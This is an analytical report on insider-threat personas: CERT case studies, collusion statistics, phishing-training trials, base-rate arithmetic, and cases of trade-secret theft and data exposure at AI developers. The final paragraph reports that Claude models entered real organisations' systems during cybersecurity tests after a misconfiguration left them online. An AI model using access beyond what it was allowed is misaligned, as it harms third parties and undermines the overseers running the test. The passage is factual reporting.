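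These three types cover convicted insiders well. Only 22 of the 371 cases (6%) fit none of them, although some fit more than one. Coverage is high partly because CERT excluded espionage and accidental damage from the 371 cases. The 2021 edition lists seven types, including unintentional incidents, espionage and workplace violence.

The crimes also unfold differently. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a book chapter by CERT's researchers, reports that almost every sabotage case followed one distinct pattern. The employer has a chance to stop a saboteur during the preparation, when the insider plants malicious code or creates a hidden account. It has much less time to stop someone stealing designs, because it can detect the theft only while the files are leaving.

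Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined fraud in US financial services in *Insider Threat Study*. According to the Software Engineering Institute's announcement of the results, *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* (2012), the average insider had been in the job for more than five years before starting the fraud, and the employer then took nearly three years to notice. Theft of intellectual property (IP) tends to happen around the time the insider leaves. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) found that 56% of IP thieves stole within a month of leaving, compared with 9% of insiders across all crimes in CERT's repository.

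This difference may explain the conflicting advice from Gartner and Dtex. The 62% of malicious insiders who, by Gartner's count, want a second income resemble the people in CERT's fraud cases, while Dtex's advice to watch joiners and leavers suits the IP thefts. Very few of the IP thieves stole in order to sell, although CERT's researchers had expected them to want money too. Most took the material to a new job, to a business of their own, or to a foreign government or organisation. A company that wants to protect research should therefore pay more attention to departures than it would if it relied on the 62% figure.

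The files also suggest that the disgruntled employee in Verizon's and IBM's schemes is uncommon and usually commits sabotage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 malicious insiders (4.6%), 34 of whom committed sabotage. That fits Verizon's definition better than IBM's, which includes theft. The count may be low, since a court file might not mention an employee's mood unless it helped to prove the case.

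### The entitled independent and the ambitious leader

Moore and colleagues found no single pattern for theft of intellectual property, so they described two. The *entitled independent* (27 cases) acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The *ambitious leader* (21 cases) recruits insiders to steal for some larger purpose. All 48 thefts took place in the United States and led to a prosecution there. The researchers chose cases with enough information to understand what had happened.

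| | Entitled independent (27 cases) | Ambitious leader (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Stole within own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
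| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% |

The groups are so small that 10% of the ambitious leaders is two people. If the cases were a random sample, planning would be the only difference in the table that was statistically significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). But planning is almost part of the definition of an ambitious leader, since recruiting other people takes time.

The evidence for entitlement is weaker. CERT had no systematic interviews about how the thieves felt, so the researchers inferred entitlement partly from whether someone had helped develop the stolen material. By that measure the ambitious leaders were more entitled, since 62% of them had helped, compared with 37% of the entitled independents. One of the paper's main hypotheses is that entitled independents are more likely to steal from their own area of work and to have helped develop what they take,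 but its table shows the opposite on both points. The researchers also count theft despite a signed IP agreement as a sign of entitlement. Such an agreement states that the employer owns the work, so a thief who ignored it could equally have known the theft was wrong and gone ahead.

The idea of entitlement is also older than these cases. In the late 1990s Eric Shaw, Keven Ruby and Jerrold Post studied "dangerous insiders" in IT through interviews, earlier research and case studies. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* lists the traits they identified: computer dependency, social and personal frustration, lack of empathy, entitlement, reduced loyalty and ethical flexibility. They related these traits to two groups of personality disorders. The narcissistic and antisocial group was the most common in studies of spies, though people with such traits rarely do anything malicious. Shaw,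 a clinical psychologist, later co-wrote CERT's paper on IP theft. At least one of the CERT researchers therefore already regarded entitlement as a warning sign, so they didn't derive the entitled independent from case files alone.

Moore and colleagues found the two profiles "only through extensive group discussion". They say the cases could be divided in other ways and warn that the results cannot be generalised with confidence. They are open about how they derived the profiles, but they report no test of whether two people classifying the cases separately would agree.

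Others dropped some of this caution when they adopted the profiles. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a paper for the security vendor Symantec, describes an "Entitled Disgruntled Thief" and a "Machiavellian Leader", which appear to be CERT's entitled independent and ambitious leader. CERT found signs of dissatisfaction in only a third of entitled independents, so "disgruntled" would misdescribe most of them. *Insider Threat Profile Case Study*, by another vendor, Securonix, states that ambitious leaders made up about one in five of the cases, but CERT's figure was 21 of 48, or 44%.

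Securonix's number may come from a different figure in CERT's paper, the share of thefts in which the insider worked with at least one other insider (about 19% of 48, or nine cases). At most nine cases can therefore fit Securonix's description of a leader who recruits colleagues and leaves with them, and at least 12 of the 21 ambitious leader cases involved only one insider. CERT included cases in which the leader was an outsider, and treated a wish to help a foreign company or government as an implicit form of recruitment, so the person who steals in an "ambitious leader" case may be neither ambitious nor a leader.

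### Scientists, engineers and foreign beneficiaries

*Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 thefts in CERT's files that were meant to benefit an organisation abroad. Scientists and engineers committed 21 of them (72%), but made up only 21% of insiders who stole IP for a domestic beneficiary.

The stolen material included a formula that had cost more than half a billion dollars to develop. At least 18 of the insiders took material both related to their own jobs and outside them, which is easier with broad access. The sample excludes classified and export-controlled information, so it represents commercial research better than weapons laboratories.

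Insiders tried to conceal 27 of the 29 thefts, for example by lying in exit interviews, using colleagues' logins or deleting files. Where the method is known, none used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. This fits poorly with DTEX's "super malicious insider" persona, because hiding a theft seems to be normal and often takes little skill.

The 29 cases also show how much a profile depends on the rule for applying it. The 2011 paper counted all 12 thefts with a foreign beneficiary as ambitious leader cases. The 2013 paper assigned nine or ten of the 29 to entitled independents (the text implies nine and the chart shows ten). The newer cases may have been different, but the 2011 rule treats wanting to help a foreign company as recruitment, so it would probably have put nearly all 29 under the ambitious leader. The 2013 paper gives more weight to who contacted whom.

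### How often an outsider takes part

The largest published count is in the Software Engineering Institute's 2019 slides. They cover malicious insiders in US cases of fraud, sabotage, IP theft and misuse, mostly from federal criminal courts, and leave out cases that a court dismissed or the parties settled. The chart accounts for 1,105 people:

| Who else took part? | Insiders | Share of known cases |
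|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 683 | 70% |
| Outsiders only | 171 | 17% |
| Outsiders and other insiders | 67 | 7% |
| Other insiders only | 61 | 6% |
| Unknown | 123 | – |

An outsider therefore took part in 24% of the known cases. If outsiders also took part in every unknown case, their share of all cases would be 33%, and if they took part in none, it would be 22%. Either way, most convicted insiders acted without an outsider, and in the known cases lone wolves outnumber collaborators by nearly three to one. The 61 people who worked only with colleagues fit neither category, because Gartner's collaborator must have an outside partner and a lone wolf must act alone.

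IBM gives different figures in its article on five insider types. It attributes 48.32% of insider incidents to collusion of any kind and 16.75% to collusion between insiders and outsiders. It credits these figures to an unnamed study by CERT, whose name it wrongly expands as "Community Emergency Response Team". The source is probably *The Frequency and Impact of Insider Collusion*, a June 2016 post on the Software Engineering Institute's blog. The institute lists the post beside its 2019 figures, and the title and date fit.

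The 16.75% figure is close to the 2019 share of insiders who worked only with outsiders (15.5% of all 1,105 people), so it may leave out those who worked with both outsiders and colleagues. Including them raises the 2019 share to about 21.5%.

The 48.32% figure is much harder to explain. If it is right, at least 31.6% of incidents (48.32 − 16.75) involved collusion with other insiders, with or without an outsider. The matching 2019 share is 11.6% (128 of 1,105 people). All forms of collusion together account for 27% in 2019, and would reach only 38% if every unknown case involved an accomplice. The two counts may use different samples, and the 2019 slides count people where IBM refers to incidents. IBM may also have misread a percentage that applied to a smaller group. Because IBM describes collusion with outsiders as probably the rarest form of criminal insider risk, a company should not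 plan as if half of its malicious insiders have accomplices.

The outsider's share also varies with the crime and with what the researchers asked:

| Cases | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insiders, 2019 | An outsider recruited or induced the insider | 14% |
| Fraud in financial services, 2012 | Any collusion, almost always with outsiders | 16% |
| IP thefts, 2011 | Someone outside actively recruited the insider | 25% |
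| IP thefts for foreign beneficiaries, 2013 | A foreign organisation made the first contact | 21% |
| IP thefts for foreign beneficiaries, 2013 | A foreign organisation played a part or knew | 62% |

The fraud figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Accountants are good at fraud*, a report on the study by Cummings and colleagues. The last two rows describe the same 29 cases. In six of them, a foreign organisation made contact and supplied money or technical means. In 11, the insider made the approach and apparently received no help with the theft. In the other 12, there was some communication, but it was unclear who started it. CERT classed all 12 as externally influenced, so these unclear cases make up 12 of the 18 behind the 62% figure.

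The collaborator is probably more common than these files show. Employees often don't report approaches from outsiders. In MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent staff messages modelled on those of real foreign recruiters, and no more than 39% reported them. Prosecutors may also have little reason to look for the person who asked for the files if they can convict the employee on download records alone.

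CERT's counts also leave out most spying for foreign states. PERSEREC, a US defence research centre on personnel security, has studied such cases, covering 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences since 1947. It also sorts cases by offence, into types including classic espionage, leaks and acting as a foreign government's agent. Researchers in this field ask whether each spy volunteered or was recruited, and whether a recruit's first contact was an intelligence service or a friend or relative. This gives more detail than Gartner's single distinction, under which a volunteer and a recruit may both count as collaborators.

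### When the outsider arrives

Insiders can collaborate with outsiders without being recruited by them. In the 2019 data, 238 insiders worked with outsiders, but outsiders had recruited or induced only 157, so at least a third of the 238 had not been recruited. Some partners are also unlike the competitor or foreign state in IBM's description of the collaborator. In one case in the CERT book, an employee copied trade secrets worth $40 million for a side business she had started with her husband.

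Outsiders matter to many supposedly independent thieves too. CERT's diagram of the entitled independent includes a "precipitating event", with a proposal from a competitor as the example. Across both profiles, 65% of the thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company when they stole. An employee who takes files to a new employer is a collaborator if the employer asked for them and a lone wolf if it only offered a job and did not expect them, though he might copy the same files either way.

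Several cases changed over time. One woman who was looking for a job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send him confidential information at first, but as the friendship grew and he kept asking, she sent more and more. She is both a pawn, because he deceived her about who he was, and a collaborator, because she knew the information belonged to her employer. CERT counts this as an ambitious leader case, with the man as the leader.

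In another case, a senior research engineer went to his country of birth to give a lecture, and an organisation there offered him a consultancy. It paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets over more than five years. His employer found out only when it interviewed a former worker from that organisation for a job. Nothing in CERT's account suggests that he was looking for a buyer before the trip.

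In CERT's model, such people continue because a plan becomes harder to abandon the more time they invest in it, and because an outside partner can blackmail them once they have taken part. The two profiles begin in almost the same way, and CERT built its model of the ambitious leader by extending its model of the entitled independent. Some of the 27 independents may be people whom nobody had approached yet. In 37% of those cases, the insider took the information just in case, with no specific plan for it. The cases show that people can move between Gartner's types, but Moore and colleagues don't count how many did.

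Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), whose work the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) now continues, reviewed insider cases from the UK and abroad in its Insider Data Collection Study. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* classifies insiders partly by timing, separating people who join an organisation to harm it from those who are prompted to act after joining. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* highlights employees in the study who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. Checks before hiring can stop someone who already plans to cause harm, but they can't detect a change of loyalty that happens later.

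None of Gartner's four personas specifies when an insider's intention to do harm began. Someone who joins an organization to do harm usually counts as a collaborator if a state sent him and a lone wolf if he chose the target himself. *The Enemy Within* (2016), a paper on terrorism, argues that this kind of infiltration has received too little attention. The North Korean IT workers in Verizon's 2026 report also take jobs under false pretences, though mainly to earn wages.

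CPNI's case collection supports another addition to the personas. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most IT cases into five kinds: helping outsiders break into a network, taking sensitive information, illegal lookups and corruption of processes, sabotage, and fraud. "Illegal lookups" covers the curious hospital workers in Verizon's breach data, who fit the existing personas badly.

Monica Whitty has taken the question of timing further by studying sequences of events. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (2018) used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. In *The prince of insiders* (2024), Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues used court documents on 86 IP thefts to look for several pathways to the crime. They used behaviour sequence analysis, which measures how often one event follows another and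 whether that is more often than chance would predict. For example, it could show whether a refused promotion tends to come before or after contact with a competitor. A persona can't represent that order because it describes the insider at a single moment.

The study also used large language models to assess the thieves' personalities from the court documents. These assessments need more caution because prosecutors and judges write much of that material after the theft to explain it. A greedy or calculating personality in the text may therefore partly reflect the case against the defendant.

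### The missing comparison group

Files on guilty insiders can show what thieves have in common, but not whether other employees share it. Suppose 1,000 engineers resign from a group of companies in a year and ten of them steal designs, six in their last month. Suppose also that all six make unusually large downloads, and that 10% of the 990 honest leavers do the same because they are saving personal files or handing over their work. An alarm for large downloads would then flag six thieves and 99 innocent people, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. This would happen even though the share of thefts in the last month is close to CERT's finding that 56% of IP thieves steal within a month of leaving.

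The same problem affects the finding about scientists and engineers. They committed 72% of the thefts for foreign beneficiaries, but they may also make up most of the people with access to what a foreign company would want. In 22 of the 29 cases, the insider was born in the beneficiary's country. This is even harder to interpret, because investigators may look more closely at employees with foreign ties, and the files contain no count of the many foreign-born engineers who took nothing.

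CERT's researchers attempted one comparison with the wider workforce. Men committed 92% of the IP thefts in the 2011 sample, so the researchers checked US employment statistics to see whether men simply held most of the relevant jobs. Women held 12.9% of architecture and engineering jobs but 45.8% of those in biological science and 49.9% of those in sales. The researchers called the result inconsistent and advised companies to focus on jobs and patterns of behaviour instead of demographic traits.

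Detection distorts the sample in other ways. Some thieves exposed themselves by using what they had stolen. One demonstrated a slightly modified copy of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues saw it. An engineer who quietly uses a stolen result in a new employer's laboratory is much less likely to appear in the files. CERT has no case of a system administrator stealing IP, and its researchers acknowledge that some administrators may be doing so without getting caught.

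Victims also keep cases out of court. Kowalski and colleagues list the usual reasons: too little damage, too little evidence, and fear of publicity. A company whose main asset is unpublished research may also avoid court because a trial could draw attention to that research.

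## Experiments and interviews on whether personas describe stable kinds of people

Words such as "pawn" and "goof" sound like descriptions of character, but they could also describe situations that almost anyone can get into, such as reading a convincing email at the end of a long shift. If they describe character, the same few people should cause trouble repeatedly, and an employer could find them and then retrain or watch them. If they describe situations, most of next year's pawns will be people who have never clicked on a bad link before.

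Phishing simulations are more useful than court files for testing whether personas describe stable kinds of people. Court files can't settle the question because they include only people who did harm. In a simulation, an employer sends its own staff fake phishing emails, records who clicks, and repeats the test on the same people for months or years. The results provide good evidence about pawns and a little about goofs.

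### MITRE's three non-malicious insiders

MITRE separates mistaken and outsmarted insiders from negligent ones because the word "negligent" implies intent and blame. It attributes many genuine mistakes to people having too many tasks and too few resources. It compares being outsmarted by a new trick to a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it.

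The mistaken and outsmarted types therefore describe situations, since anyone can be overworked or meet an unfamiliar trick. Only the negligent insider, who knows the rule and does not care, is defined by an attitude, and even that may not extend to every rule. A scientist who ignores the ban on personal cloud storage may still be careful about escorting visitors.

MITRE warns that remedial training or reporting the error to a supervisor can leave such employees feeling helpless and less vigilant. It says it has seen employers respond badly in this way, but it cites no experiment. Phishing trials show that retraining achieves little. They provide much less evidence on whether blame makes people less careful, and some of that evidence suggests the opposite.

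### The San Diego trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 full-time employees to five groups and sent each person about one fake email a month, using ten different emails. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. The pages were static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about that specific email. In the fifth group, the control group, they saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

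The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about the vacation policy. The title of the university's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, is slightly too strong, because the training had a real but small effect. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, so the training had little chance to work.

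In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails. If the medical centre had labelled everyone who clicked in the first month a pawn, it would have missed about five in six of the people who eventually clicked.

The trial also provides some evidence about goofs. Annual security training was compulsory, but on average about 16% of employees were overdue. They were breaking a rule, although some may have forgotten. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how often these employees and those who had finished the course within the past month clicked. If carelessness were one general trait, the overdue employees should have clicked more often.

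### Other trials, and what they imply about blame

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Some watched lectures, some also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training before the test. Each person then received one fake phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicks, while harder emails raised the click rate from 7% to 15%. But the control group had only 462 people, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect smaller than about three percentage points, including one the size of San Diego's.

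*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that employees became less likely to fall for fake emails over a year in which they received up to ten of them alongside regular training. A decline over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails, because some emails can attract many times more clicks than others.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that bears most directly on MITRE's argument. The researchers sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Some of those who clicked saw training material, and others received only a warning about the consequences of failing more tests. The warning worked at least as well as the training, so the researchers concluded that the reminder, not the content, produced the benefit. Making the most susceptible employees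 complete the training didn't significantly improve their results. In interviews, even these employees said that the material taught them nothing new or useful, and that they had clicked because they weren't paying attention, often under time pressure.

This supports MITRE's view that remedial training is the wrong response to an honest error, but not its claim about blame. Employees who received a warning did not give up on vigilance, at least within six weeks. But an automated warning is milder than a report to a supervisor, so the result doesn't refute that claim either.

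Training can backfire for a different reason. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) was an earlier trial by Lain and others with 14,733 employees. In the half that received training pages, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Lain and colleagues later suggested that some employees might have mistaken the training page for a tool protecting them from real attacks. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues also suspect that clicking without consequences makes people bolder. In their data, employees who had clicked and seen a training page were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next fake email, which we wouldn't expect if they felt helpless.

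Overconfidence and helplessness need nearly opposite remedies, since an overconfident employee may need to feel that the mistake mattered. An employer could test MITRE's claim by randomly varying how it responds to honest errors and counting the suspicious messages each group reports.

### Repeat clickers and chance

Some people click repeatedly, and one employee in San Diego fell for every email. But in a large group, a few people would click repeatedly by chance even if everyone were equally susceptible. The last column below shows the results expected if every employee had the same chance of falling for a given email, using Ho and colleagues' average failure rate for that email.

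| Emails the employee fell for | Actual share of employees | Expected share if all were equally susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | about 65% |
| At least two | 25.9% | about 25% |
| At least three | 9.8% | about 5% |
| At least four | 3.5% | about 1% |

Employees clearly differed in how often they clicked, but the differences were modest. Fewer employees clicked at all than chance predicts, and about twice as many as predicted clicked three or more times. The 8% who clicked most often accounted for roughly 30% of all clicks, compared with a little under a quarter expected by chance.

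The 2021 trial had a similar pattern. Over 15 months and eight emails, 32% of employees clicked at least once and 9.8% at least twice. The researchers also randomly added warnings to some groups' emails, which cut clicks by about two-thirds. If everyone with the same kind of warning had been equally susceptible, about 8% would still have clicked at least twice. Chance and the warnings could therefore explain most of the repeat clickers in that company without any differences in character.

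Hydari and colleagues make the best case for a lasting trait. They analysed 17 campaigns involving 19,341 employees at a US university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers asked whether the first click changed people or only revealed who was already prone to clicking. Before they adjusted for lasting differences between employees, a click seemed to raise the chance of another by 10 to 12 percentage points. One adjustment reduced the effect to 1.4 points, which suggests that lasting differences accounted for 85–90% of the apparent effect. But their preferred method gives an effect of 7.1 points, which suggests that lasting differences accounted for less than half of the apparent effect.

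A lasting difference may also come from a person's job rather than their personality. Hydari and colleagues list high-pressure roles as a possible cause, and someone may hold such a role for years. In the 2021 trial, staff who mostly used one specialised program, such as branch workers, clicked more than both frequent and infrequent computer users. The kind of email matters too. At the university, a click raised the chance of another by 4 percentage points if the next email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and by 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. An employee might therefore fit the pawn persona when an email imitates an urgent request from the boss, but not when it offers a gift voucher.

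Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Gordon and colleagues of people who had failed at least five simulations in two years. Their employer made them take an intensive course, but they still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five tests. "Pawn" may fairly describe something lasting about this small group.

Both findings can be true because a high-risk group can be too small to cause most of the clicks. At the university, about 12.5% of employees clicked on a typical email, or 125 of every 1,000. About 25 of those 125 would click on the next email, as would about 81 of the other 875. Three-quarters of the clicks on the next email would therefore come from people who had not clicked on the last one, even though each of them was less than half as likely to click as someone who had.

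### Eight per cent of employees and 80% of incidents

The security vendor Mimecast reports a much higher concentration in *The state of human risk in 2026* (2026), with 8% of employees responsible for 80% of security incidents. It doesn't give the number of incidents, the period covered or the method for deciding who was responsible.

The number of incidents is essential because rare events always involve few people. If a company with 1,000 employees has 100 incidents in a year, no more than 10% of employees can be responsible for all of them, however similar the staff are. The table shows the smallest share of employees who would account for 80% of incidents if incidents were distributed randomly across all employees.

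| Incidents per 100 employees | Share of employees behind 80% of incidents by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 200 | 53% |

Mimecast's figure is almost exactly what chance would produce if there were ten incidents per 100 employees, but it would be strong evidence that a few employees cause most incidents if there were 100. Readers can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. Even if a few employees do cause most incidents, the reason might be their jobs, since an accountant who opens 50 invoices a day has more chances to make a mistake than a colleague who opens one a week.

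Mimecast recommends identifying the most vulnerable people in an organisation and giving them targeted training. A company could first check whether the people with the most incidents in one year also have the most in the next. If the 8% with the most incidents are mostly different people each year, they were unlucky, and the company should spend the money on protecting everyone.

### How many people match a detailed persona

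Many personas also combine several features, such as a job, a grievance and a money problem. Software designers use similar personas to represent customers. *The Personas' New Clothes* (Chapman and Milham, 2006), by two Microsoft researchers, points out that each added feature excludes people. One published persona, a small business owner called Patrick, had at least 21 features. If half the population had each feature, and the features were independent of each other, only about 134 people in the United States would match him.

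Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, used six market research surveys, with between 268 and 10,307 respondents each, to test how many people fit a persona-like description. By their formula, a description with five features, each with two to four possible values, should fit about 0.5% of people. They also drew 10,000 random combinations of answers from each survey and counted the respondents who matched each one. The number of matches fell quickly as they added features. In five of the six surveys, at least 99% of combinations with nine or more features matched nobody.

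The same arithmetic applies to insiders. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has a persona for a design thief: an engineer (30% of staff) who has held the job for over five years (40%), recently missed a promotion (20%), mostly works from home (30%) and has money trouble (15%). If these features are independent, the share of employees who fit all five is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.00108, or about 11 of the 10,000.

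Suppose also that ten employees steal designs each year, and that people who fit the persona are 20 times as likely to steal as the average employee. Each of the 11 then has a 2% chance of stealing, so together they account for about 0.2 of the ten thefts. Nearly all the thieves are therefore people who don't fit the persona, even though those who fit it are a high-risk group. In reality some features are correlated, which would increase the number of matches, but even five times as many matches would account for only about one theft in ten.

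Gartner's four personas largely avoid this problem because each has only two or three defining features. Each persona therefore fits far more people but gives little information about them. Intel's stories about Anya and Tom are at the other extreme, and Casey offers them only as illustrations.

Chapman and colleagues tested random descriptions. A carefully written persona should fit more people than a random description does, and the researchers suggest comparing the two numbers to check. They did not test whether personas are useful, and they accept that an inaccurate one could still inspire a designer.

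Chapman and Milham also object that no evidence can refute a fictional person. If data show that most small business owners are unlike Patrick, his creators can reply that he was never meant to be typical. They propose giving the same data to several teams to see whether the teams produce similar personas, a test that would work equally well with insider case files. They also cite Rönkkö, who studied three design projects and found that personas mainly served to justify decisions that people had made for other reasons. A security team could easily use insider personas in the same way to defend a purchase.

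### What practitioners think of insider types

Security staff might find types useful even if the types are not stable. *VISTA* (Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent through LinkedIn to more than 3,000 senior executives, of whom 154 replied. Only 23 of them (15%) said they used insider types in their daily work. Heads of information security and technology, who have the most relevant jobs, made up 57% of the respondents, or about 88 people, so at least 65 of them did not use types. The true share of users may be lower, since people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. On the other hand, the published question says "insider topologies" instead of "typologies", and some executives may have said no because they didn't understand the question.

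The executives complained that existing schemes oversimplify and neglect unintentional harm, and one asked for "more angles/dimensions". Renaud and colleagues responded with a scheme of 19 types collected from 102 papers. They group the types by whether insiders know the rules, whether they comply, whether they intend the harm and whose interests they serve. Gartner's personas all appear under other names. The pawn is "naïve", the goof "negligent", the lone wolf "malevolent" and the collaborator a "colluder".

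The example cases don't correspond as closely. VISTA classifies Edward Snowden, IBM's example of a lone wolf, as a "hero", and Greg Chung, IBM's example of a collaborator, as "state sponsored". VISTA does account for circumstances with its "depleted" type, which describes employees who are overworked or badly treated. The definition says that these employees are not deliberately malicious, but the example is Joshua Schulte, who was convicted of leaking classified CIA documents. The example of the "violent" insider is a dismissed employee who destroyed 21 gigabytes of data and would fit "ex-employee" at least as well.

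Renaud and colleagues checked their list against 72 news reports and gave one example of each type. This shows that the scheme can accommodate many kinds of cases, but not that two people would sort those cases the same way. Agreement is probably harder to reach with 19 types than with four. Their paper also repeats Gartner's figure that 62% of malicious insiders want a second income, but applies it to all "insider threats".

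Interviews with practitioners suggest that the vocabulary can cause problems. In *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence*, Kennedy interviewed 14 people in Britain with between five and 45 years' experience of personnel security. Five raised concerns about the language that security staff use. One called "insider threat" a "really hostile term" that human resources departments dislike, and others preferred to talk about employees' welfare or vulnerability. A hostile label may make colleagues and managers less willing to report someone, which matters because all 14 interviewees thought that security teams would probably not be the first to notice a problem. All 14 also thought that an AI system could become an insider, and Kennedy concludes that a taxonomy limited to people is out of date.

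Kennedy set out to study how organisations manage insider risk, not whether types help them do it. Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024) considered that question in *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, a review of 82 papers. They think taxonomies may help an organisation work out which insiders its assets are likely to attract. A government office with politically sensitive documents, for example, has more reason to worry about ideologues than most companies do. But Ruohonen and Saddiqa found it unclear how useful the types are in empirical research, partly because employers and public authorities don't make data on the insiders they catch easily available.

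## Cases involving highly trusted research staff

Employers select scientists and engineers carefully, often pay them very well, and have to give many of them broad access to sensitive technical assets. Persona schemes based on ordinary office staff may fit them badly. Only a few cases are public, but court filings, official inquiries and companies' own statements describe some of them in detail. Some of these accounts are court findings, while others are unproven accusations.

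### Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to see confidential material about them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted the contents into a note-taking application and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company in China, and he did not tell Google about either the company or the job.

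Google noticed further uploads in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, which Google found three weeks later, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a chief executive.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than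 a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case against Xuechen Li is at a much earlier stage, and the details come from his former employer, xAI. Its *Complaint* (2025) describes him as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, with access across its entire technical system. In June and July 2025 he sold about $7 million of company stock. xAI alleges that on the day he received the last of the money, he copied confidential files, which he had renamed and compressed, to personal storage and deleted his system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying two weeks after he resigned and that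 he admitted it in writing with his lawyer present.

A judge granted xAI temporary relief in September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files. The order was not a final finding of theft, and Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). OpenAI later withdrew the job offer, Courthouse News reports. The suit and an FBI investigation were ongoing in June 2026, according to heise's *AI secrets*.

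### Dismissals and accidents at AI developers

In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said such sharing was normal at the time, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also linked his dismissal to a memo he had written criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Far less is public about Izmailov, and no court has examined either dismissal.

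The facts are clearer in Microsoft's case because the company confirmed them. In September 2023 the security firm Wiz reported that Microsoft AI researchers had published a link on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to share some AI models held in cloud storage. The link opened the entire storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Visitors could also alter and delete files. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. One of its scanning systems had detected the link earlier, but the company had wrongly treated the alert as a false positive.

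In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, which it grouped into three incidents. According to the test instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic later examined four incidents, all from tests built by the same outside partner, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies as Irregular.

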